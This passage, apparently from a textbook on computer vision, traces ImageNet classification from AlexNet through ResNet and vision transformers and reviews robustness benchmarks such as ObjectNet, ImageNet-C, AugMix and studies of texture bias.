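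The five networks without extra data had an error of 16.4%, and the ImageNet results page lists both this entry and the 15.3% entry that used extra data. Textbooks quote different figures, with *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) giving 16.4% and Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* giving 15.3%. The lower error is the fairer one to call the winning score, but 16.4% is better for comparing methods because the runner-up had only the contest data. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, still eight points below the runner-up, which combined classifiers for four kinds of hand-engineered feature. One of the networks with extra data had an error of 16.6% by itself, but it also had an additional layer, so it is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the 15 million images.

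AlexNet's team beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, according to the organisers' analysis on the ImageNet site. AlexNet also did better on the photographs from the 2010 contest, with a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published Fisher vector result.

### What the first filters learned

AlexNet's first-layer weights start as random noise. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so its trained weights can be displayed as a small picture. Most of the 96 pictures show stripes or edges at various angles and widths, and others show blobs of colour. The filters on one graphics card mostly responded to patterns regardless of colour, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colours. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

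The striped filters measure how brightness changes in a particular direction, which is roughly what Dalal and Triggs had designed HOG to do. Training had arrived at something close to what researchers had chosen by hand, which suggests that SIFT and HOG were a sensible first step. But HOG uses nine directions and a single fine scale, and it doesn't record colour contrasts as such. The stripes in AlexNet's filters came in several widths, and training determined how many filters responded to colour.

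AlexNet differed from the hand-engineered systems mainly in the layers above its edge filters, where training determined how to combine edges into textures, parts and objects. A Fisher vector, by contrast, summarizes the whole image from small patches in one step. Edge filters alone do not explain AlexNet's result, since the crude model that Pinto and colleagues tested also consisted of 96 striped filters and failed once objects varied in position, size and pose.

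### Why it worked in 2012

AlexNet used an established design. Yann LeCun and colleagues had been training convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits since 1989. Their best-known version, LeNet, alternated convolution with pooling and ended in fully connected layers. Dive into Deep Learning describes AlexNet as LeNet scaled up. Most researchers, however, preferred hand-engineered features for object recognition. When Krizhevsky and colleagues republished their paper in 2017, they recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

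They blamed the long delay on a shortage of labelled images and computing power, and called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Earlier collections such as Caltech101 had at most tens of thousands of images. AlexNet overfitted even with 1.2 million images, so a network of its size would have been unlikely to work well on the smaller collections. Graphics cards made it possible to train the network in days.

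Still, the dataset cannot explain the ten-point lead, because the Fisher vector teams had trained on the same photographs. The method made the difference, although it needed a dataset of this size to work. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) gave even more credit to design, arguing that progress since 2012 had come mainly from new ideas and architectures. They pointed out that the top entries of 2014 had used no new sources of data. The two accounts are compatible, since the first explains why convolutional networks overtook hand-engineered features and the second explains why they kept improving.

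### Deeper networks

By 2013 most contest entries were convolutional networks, and the winner, Clarifai, had a top-5 error of 11.7%. Over the next two years, the largest gains came from networks with more layers.

| Year | Network | Layers with weights | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, contest data only | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2014 | VGG (second place) | up to 19 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.7% |
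| 2015 | ResNet | up to 152 | 3.57% |

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, using a family of networks named VGG after their group at Oxford. They used 3 by 3 filters throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 7 by 7 filters, but with fewer weights. If every layer has *C* inputs and *C* outputs per position, the three small layers need 3 × 3² × *C*² = 27*C*² weights and the large one needs 49*C*². The small layers also apply the ReLU three times instead of once. When they replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers in one network with a single 5 by 5 layer, the top-1 error rose by 7 points. Increasing the depth from 11 to 19 layers lowered the error, after which the gains levelled off. They also dropped a step from AlexNet that scaled down a filter's output where neighbouring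 filters responded strongly. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported that this step reduced top-5 error by 1.2 points, but it did not improve VGG's results.

VGG's deepest version had 144 million weights. GoogLeNet, from Szegedy and colleagues at Google, had about a twelfth as many as AlexNet. It consists largely of "Inception modules", each of which applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side, along with pooling, and joins the results. To save computation, 1 by 1 filters first compress the input to the larger filters. The first module receives 192 numbers per position and has 32 filters of 5 by 5. Applying these directly would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Compressing the 192 numbers to 16 first takes 3,072 weights, and the 5 by 5 filters then need only 12,800, which is about a tenth as many in total. Szegedy and colleagues derived the design from a theory about sparse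 networks but cautioned that the theory might not explain its success.

Adding still more layers made networks harder to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, solved much of this problem at Microsoft with ResNet. An ordinary block of layers turns its input *x* into some new output *H*(*x*). A residual block computes only a correction *F*(*x*) and adds it to the input:

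output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

If a residual block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push its weights towards zero for the input to pass through unchanged, whereas an ordinary block would have to learn to copy its input. The addition also helps backpropagation, because the derivative of the output *x* + *F*(*x*) with respect to *x* is 1 + *F*′(*x*), so part of the error signal reaches earlier layers undiminished. The deepest ResNet had eight times as many layers as VGG but needed less computation. In 2017, SENet reduced the error to 2.25%, and the organisers ended the classification contest.

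Nearly all of this improvement came while the training images stayed the same, which is strong evidence that architecture and training methods matter. But the organisers had gathered the test and training photographs in the same way, so the contest could not show whether the deeper networks would also do better on photographs collected differently.

### The vision transformer

Krizhevsky and colleagues had argued that convolutional networks are easy to train because they assume, mostly correctly, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, relies much less on these assumptions. It cuts a 224 by 224 image into, for example, 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a list of numbers with learned weights, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. In a step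 called attention, it computes three more lists for every patch: a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, it multiplies that patch's query with the key of every patch, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a match score for each. A softmax turns the scores into shares. With only three patches and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the patch's new description would start from the three values mixed in those proportions. Further learned layers process the result, and the network repeats attention and these layers a dozen times or more before a final layer produces the class scores. Even in the first layer, a patch with a mug's handle can draw on a patch at the other end of the image, and the shares depend on the image's content, whereas a convolutional filter always combines the same neighbours with the same weights. A vision transformer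 usually needs more training images, or heavier augmentation, to match a convolutional network of similar size because it has fewer assumptions built in.

### Using ImageNet features for other tasks

Networks trained for the contest proved useful well beyond its 1,000 classes. Krizhevsky and colleagues first saw signs of this when they compared images by the 4,096 numbers in AlexNet's last hidden layer. The training images closest to a photograph of an elephant or a dog showed the same kind of animal in various poses, even though their pixels had little in common.

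DeCAF, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that also entered the 2013 contest, used the outputs of an ImageNet-trained network as ready-made features. Its developers kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier for each new task. Simonyan and Zisserman did the same with VGG and a linear SVM, and reported excellent results on other image collections. Earlier systems had used the same kind of classifier on Fisher vectors, so the improvement over them had to come from the learned features.

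This was good evidence that the features were general, but it did not show that the networks were robust. A robustness test gives the network no labelled examples from the new collection, while in these experiments the classifier learned from such examples and could adjust to the collection's peculiarities.

### The comparison with human error

In 2014 the contest organisers measured how well people did at the same task. Their volunteers saw a test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures, and chose five classes. Russakovsky and colleagues found this extremely hard for untrained people, so they relied on two who had practised. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

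In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% and described it as the first published result to surpass humans on the ImageNet contest. ResNet followed with 3.57%, and surveys such as *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) repeated that it had "exceeded human-level accuracy". The human level was one person's error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images. With that many images, chance alone gives an uncertainty of about one point either way, several times the difference between 5.1% and 4.94%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean machines were better than humans at object recognition in general.

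The types of mistake support that warning. Of the better volunteer's errors, 37% were confusions between similar animals (ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog) and 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. These errors come more from not knowing ImageNet's classes than from failing to see what is in a picture. Of GoogLeNet's errors, 21% involved small or thin objects, 13% photographs with colour filters, and 6% drawings, statues or toys. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed none of the volunteer's errors to these causes.

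Wrong labels are a further difficulty. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. If the test images are similar, a network with a top-5 error of 3.57% must have included many wrong labels among its five guesses. The network can learn the habits of ImageNet's labellers from 1.2 million examples, whereas a person who names the object correctly gets no credit when the label is wrong.

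Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues designed a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They accepted any label that experts had judged correct for an image. They allowed only one guess, because a program with five guesses can name all five kinds of turtle in ImageNet without telling them apart. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the classes and labelled 1,000 validation images. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, which was 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. The best network of 2020 scored 95.5%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) updated the labels for the same images and reported 97.8% for a large vision transformer and 97.4% for the best of the five people. The transformer did better on animals and other organisms, but the person did better on objects, with 99.0% against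 98.1%.

Shankar and colleagues had also mixed in 1,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, the new test sets by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. All five people scored within one point of their result on the original images. Three of them had reviewed both sets of photographs for an earlier stage of the project and waited six months before the test, but the other two had never seen the images and their scores changed just as little. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. The best network fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, a far larger drop than any person's, even though it had trained on a billion Instagram images before ImageNet, roughly a thousand times as much data.

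## ObjectNet: everyday objects in unusual poses and rooms

ImageNetV2 repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, so its photographs show much the same typical poses and backgrounds. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* (2019) to avoid these regularities. They paid people to photograph household objects in randomly chosen poses and rooms instead of searching the web for images. They took the idea from experimental science, where controls remove clues that would let a subject get the right answer for the wrong reason. Assigning rooms at random, for example, removes the correlation between plates and kitchens.

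### Taking the photographs

The team began with a list of 420 household objects. They dropped 55 because people could not easily move them (beds), could not handle them safely (fire alarms) or disagreed about what they were (armbands), among other reasons. Another 52, such as golf clubs, were too rare. That left 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet.

Workers from Mechanical Turk photographed their own belongings with their phones. An app described each object in a few words, usually without a picture, so that workers asked for a mug, for example, would not look for one particular kind. It then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. To explain the rotation, the app showed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from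 the object's usual position to the required one. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it, and most objects were within about 20 degrees of the target.

These settings allow 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations. An average class has about 160 photographs, so it covers at most about a quarter of the combinations.

Workers submitted 95,824 photographs. The team checked them all by hand and kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed the object on a screen, and such images are very easy for networks to recognise. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers would have shared the same backgrounds. The checkers removed only clear violations, because a stricter rule would have favoured pictures that are easy for people to recognise.

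ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust any model. But test images on the web can end up in training data by accident, as had already happened with ImageNet and a well-known collection of bird photographs. Every ObjectNet image therefore has a thin red border, so that anyone assembling a training set can recognise the image and leave it out. Testers remove the border before running a model. The official description gives its width as one pixel, but Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page notes that it is two, so a tester who follows the description leaves a red frame around the picture.

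### The drop from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet from 2012, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, and two networks from 2018, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L. On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet.

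Newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap between the two tests stayed large. Whether the networks had become more robust depends partly on the measure, as it did for the Fisher vectors. Six years of new architectures had made little difference to the number of points lost, but the later networks kept a larger share of their accuracy. For example, a drop of 42 points would leave a network that started at 57% with 15%, about a quarter of its original accuracy, and one that started at 83% with 41%, about half.

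Seven people identified the objects present in ObjectNet scenes with about 95% accuracy, a result Barbu and colleagues called preliminary. The networks had a different task, since they had to give the single label that the team had assigned.

### How much came from pose and place

To find the cause of the drop, Barbu and colleagues broke down the ResNet-152 results by room, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They reported that accuracy mostly returned to the ImageNet level when they kept only the better settings.

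This method exaggerates the differences, because ranking the rooms separately for each class produces a gap even if the room has no effect. If ResNet-152 were right 29% of the time in every room, a class with 164 photographs, or about 41 per room, would still show an average gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms by chance. For the three viewpoints, the gap would be about 10 points. The ranking also doesn't show whether the best room was the usual one, for instance whether plates were easier to recognise in kitchens. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that typical settings helped.

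Their other argument came from fine-tuning. They made a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet, retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs, and tested it on others.

| Training images per class | Top-1, 113 shared classes | Top-1, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 (half the dataset) | 50% | 31% |

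On eleven other image collections, eight training images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. Barbu and colleagues concluded that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, not because of some peculiarity of its pictures that a network could have learned from a few examples. The rise from 29% to 50% recovered about half of the original drop, though MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* (2019) reported that the networks "improved only slightly". The comparison with other collections is also uneven, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 classes and so had less to gain from the first examples. Since only the last layer changed, the network could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones for overturned chairs.

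### Borji's objection

Ali Borji raised a different problem in *ObjectNet Dataset*, the 2020 reanalysis. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a room with several objects. If the labelled object is a chair, a network that names the lamp beside it gets no credit. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) added that top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, because all five guesses may name other objects in the room. On this view, Barbu and colleagues had confused recognising an object with finding it in a scene.

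Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures. When Borji ran the same code on the boxed areas and the whole pictures, the gain was 20 to 30 points. However, that code scored lower on whole pictures than the published results, possibly because it did not average predictions over several altered copies of each image. Accuracy on bananas rose especially sharply, from 27% to 70%.

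Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves a drop of 25 to 35 points. Borji estimated that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Borji therefore agreed with Barbu and colleagues that networks do badly on ObjectNet, and disputed only the size of the drop.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from removing clutter. Barbu and colleagues described the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as fairly tidy. Borji had not counted the objects in each picture. Cropping also enlarges the object, which helps a network whose input is only 224 by 224 pixels. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a Google study of networks trained on collections of different sizes, used Borji's boxes and found a smaller effect. The accuracy of its largest network trained only on ImageNet rose from 36.0%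 to 41.6%. The input was 480 by 480 pixels, so small objects had probably lost less detail before cropping.

Borji also found doubtful labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray that were simply wrong. Some classes are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths, and a container of pet food was recognisable only from the writing on it. Borji did not count the errors, but Volkov and colleagues later estimated them. They took the images on which two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer contradicted their corrected labels 5.30% of the time. On ObjectNet, it contradicted the original labels for 8.96% of 11,916 images. They attributed the difference to wrong labels:

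(0.0896 − 0.0530) × 11,916 ≈ 436 images

They call this a lower bound, but that assumes the models make no more mistakes on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because ObjectNet was built to be harder. In any case, 436 images are only 2.3% of the 18,574, far too few to explain a drop of 25 points or more.

Borji found that people could recognise many of the photographs only after careful study, so the photographs might be hard for everyone. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a study by members of the ObjectNet team, compared ObjectNet and ImageNet more fairly by cropping the images from both to the object. People saw 4,771 images from 50 shared classes, for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and chose among the 50 names. They found the two collections about equally difficult, but the networks still did worse on ObjectNet, especially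 on the images that people needed longest to recognise, so neither clutter nor general difficulty can account for the remaining gap.

### Testing pose and background separately

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than the factors it controls. People took the photographs with phones, often in poor indoor light, and many were taken outside the United States, where ripe oranges may be green. Each difference could lower accuracy even for an upright object in its usual room, so the overall drop in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of pose.

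*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of pose by comparing computer models of the same 51 objects upright and rotated, without any background. Viewers chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Five large vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them, SWAG, scored only 70.1% on rotated ones, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had already got wrong, which may have biased the test against networks. On the pictures that EfficientNet had got right, SWAG scored 82% and people were still nearly perfect.

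*Noise or Signal* (2020) found that networks could often classify an image correctly from its background alone, and that their accuracy fell when the background changed. *Big Transfer (BiT)* pasted 81 cut-out objects onto 41 backgrounds. A network trained only on ImageNet sometimes predicted objects that were not in the picture but would have fit the scene.

Together with ObjectNet, these experiments make a good case that networks trained on ImageNet relied on typical poses and settings. They do not measure how much of the 40 to 45 point drop each accounts for.

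ObjectNet is also limited to things people can pick up at home. It has no live animals, cars or buildings, and nothing very large, very small, fixed to a wall or dangerous. Its randomisation was imperfect. Some objects are difficult to place in certain rotations, and removing nearly half the photographs made the distribution of poses less even. The app specified the room but not the spot within it or the amount of clutter. Workers had to hold some objects in position, so a visible hand may be a clue to the class. Some classes still tend to have particular colours.

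### More training data with the same architecture

Barbu and colleagues suggested that the next large improvement might come from architectures that deal directly with viewpoint, rotation and background. Boris Katz, a member of the team, told MIT News that huge amounts of data brought diminishing returns. Their tests could not show whether new architectures would help more than additional data, because all six networks had been trained on ImageNet.

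*Big Transfer (BiT)* varied the training data as well as the size of the network. Its networks were ResNets with 50 to 152 layers, some of them with wider layers than usual. They trained on the ImageNet contest images, on the full ImageNet collection, which is about eleven times as large, or on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images. These are their top-1 scores on ObjectNet:

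| Training data | Smallest network, whole picture | Largest network, whole picture | Largest network, boxed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Full ImageNet | 35.0% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| JFT-300M | 37.6% | 58.7% | 63.8% |

Switching the largest network from the contest images to JFT-300M added 22.7 points, without any new mechanism for rotation or viewpoint. Even the smallest network did slightly better with JFT-300M than the largest did with the contest images. But the smallest network gained only 6.8 points from the bigger collection, so the gain also depended on the network's capacity. The collections differ in both size and variety, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

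More data did not fully remove the weakness. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, still lost 30 points on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects. On ObjectNet itself, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Growing ObjectNet* that CLIP and another model trained on images with text had significantly narrowed the gap, though much of the test remained unsolved.

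## Corrupted images and misleading textures

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, while synthetic shifts, made by altering existing photographs, allow more controlled tests. Researchers have used them to measure how poor image quality affects recognition and to find out whether networks recognise an object by its shape or its surface texture.

### ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways to create a test called ImageNet-C. Three of the corruptions add noise, like that caused by dim light or data errors. Four blur the picture, as an unfocused lens, frosted glass or a moving camera would. Another four imitate snow, frost, fog and changing daylight. The rest change the contrast, stretch small regions, enlarge the pixels or compress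 the file. Each corruption has five levels of severity, making 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's corruptions but allow any other training images. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, so a network trained on the test's corruptions would look more robust than it was.

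Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the images with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities, but 92.3% of those with impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. If *E*ₛ is the network's top-1 error at severity *s* and *A*ₛ is AlexNet's, then

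corruption error = Σₛ *E*ₛ / Σₛ *A*ₛ

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A network that is better on clean images will tend to score better here too. To measure only what the damage costs, the relative version subtracts the errors on clean images, *E*₀ and *A*₀:

relative corruption error = Σₛ (*E*ₛ − *E*₀) / Σₛ (*A*ₛ − *A*₀)

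Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities and ResNet-50's about 70.7%, so ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 70.7 / 88.6, or 80%. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is (70.7 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 46.8 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate by slightly more percentage points.

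### Fewer errors, similar losses

The other corruptions gave much the same result. All the networks in this table trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Top-1 error, clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
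| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell by almost a quarter, but the relative version, which measures how much accuracy is lost between clean and corrupted images, rose slightly. The scores imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell 35 points, from 56.5% on clean images to an average of about 21% on corrupted ones, and that ResNet-50's fell 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was more accurate to begin with, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

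As with ObjectNet, the conclusion depends partly on the measure. ResNet-50 kept about 52% of its correct answers, while AlexNet kept only 37%. But AlexNet also started with lower accuracy, and under Gaussian noise it fell to 11%, which left little room for a larger drop.

ResNeXt networks are ResNets whose blocks split the computation into many parallel paths. ResNeXt-50 was only one point better than ResNet-50 on clean images but 8.5 points better in mean corruption error, and the larger ResNeXt-101 was better still. DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, showed a similar pattern. The networks were trained on the same photographs, so these results are evidence that architecture and size can improve robustness, at least to this kind of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that larger networks with more redundant features are less easily disturbed.

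Repairing the images first was less successful. A standard noise-removal program raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Even very slight changes could alter a network's prediction. In a companion test of short image sequences, ResNet-18 predicted a different class from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time when only the scale changed slightly.

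### AugMix

If training on one corruption does not help with others, training on a wide variety of mild changes might. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an augmentation method based on this idea. The method sends a training image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as a small rotation, a sideways shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels. It then averages the three results with random weights and mixes the average with the original. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the chains turn it into 80, 120 and 160. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 108. If the original gets a random share of 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 108 = 103.2. A single long chain of operations could make the picture unrecognisable, but the mixture stays close to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and changes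 of contrast, colour or brightness so that the network would not be trained on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

AugMix makes two such copies of every training image and penalises the network for giving the three pictures different answers. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the predicted class probabilities and *M* is their average, the penalty is a multiple of

JS = ⅓ Σᵢ Σ꜀ *p*ᵢ(*c*) log(*p*ᵢ(*c*) / *M*(*c*))

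where *i* runs over the three pictures and *c* over the classes. With only two classes, mug and bowl, the network might give "mug" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 and 0.3 for the copies. The average is 0.6, the three inner sums are 0.23, 0 and 0.18, and the result is 0.14. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed.

Compared with ordinary training, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Error fell for all 15 corruptions, most for contrast (from 79 to 58). AugMix's score is not directly comparable with those in the table above, where a ResNet-50 with the same clean-image error as this baseline scored 76.7 instead of 80.6. With a different network on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, random operations alone cut the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the mixing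 and the penalty cut it to 11.2%.

AugMix achieved this without new photographs or a new architecture, but it is less certain how much such gains help outside the test. Taori and colleagues later found that robustness to synthetic shifts carried over only weakly to natural ones. Because web images already include plenty of blur and compression, other researchers built LAION-C, a test with stranger distortions.

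### Images with conflicting shape and texture

Noise and blur disturb fine surface detail more than outlines. A network that recognised a cat mainly by its fur would therefore be affected more than a person who recognised its shape. Results from BagNets had already suggested that surface detail could be enough for ImageNet. These versions of ResNet-50, which can only combine evidence from small patches, reached a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for the full network.

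Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the idea with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects were often pictures filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They used only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly.

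Style transfer combined the pictures by adjusting an image until a trained network's responses to it matched the layout of one picture and the overall surface statistics of another. Each pairing of one of 16 shape categories with one of 16 texture categories got five images, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same.

Ten people looked at the images in a dark booth. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and said there was no right answer.

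| Viewer | Shape decisions | Texture decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report the full figures for their own ResNet-50. It assigned 11.7% of the images to their shape category, 48.4% to their texture category, and the remaining 40% to some other category. Its share of shape decisions was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

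In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, ten other people who were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape. In another, the researchers filled an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer. The networks then preferred texture less strongly, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on how the images are made.

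### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

To see whether a network could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur might appear in broad brushstrokes or patches of flat colour, so its surface is little help in identifying its class, but its outline mostly survives. BagNets limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted images, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet made 81% of its decisions by shape. Its architecture was unchanged, so the preference for texture had come from the training images.

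Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a stronger preference for shape affects robustness. They compared four training schemes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy, clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training on both collections clearly helped. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape, which stays fairly stable when rain or noise disturbs the surface, and proposed the same explanation for the robustness of human vision. But the network trained only on repainted images, which made 81% of its decisions by shape, did no better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary network, with both classifying about 39% of the damaged images correctly on average. Training on repainted images improved the scores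 for noise but made those for brightness and several kinds of blur much worse.

On a separate set of distortions, including low contrast and random noise, the network trained only on repainted images beat the ordinary one on almost everything except blur. The better result for mixed training may be due as much to the greater variety of images as to any preference for shape. Chaithanya Mummadi and colleagues later found that stylised training images could improve robustness independently of shape preference.

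### How ordinary training favours texture

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shapes. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made of many copies of a smaller letter, so naming either letter was equally difficult in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

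Standard augmentation for ImageNet training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A piece that small may show only the flank of a dog, with useful fur texture but no outline. Training ResNet-50 with a fixed central crop instead raised the share of its decisions that followed shape from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

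Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect. In this table, each row adds one change to those above it, and the last column gives the accuracy on a set of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape decisions | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
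| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Changing the architecture made much less difference, and networks that used attention instead of convolution relied on texture about as much. Hermann and colleagues concluded that people and networks may differ here mainly because of the images they learn from. They also found that a simple classifier could extract a good deal of information about shape from a network's later layers, though the network's own answers reflected little of it.

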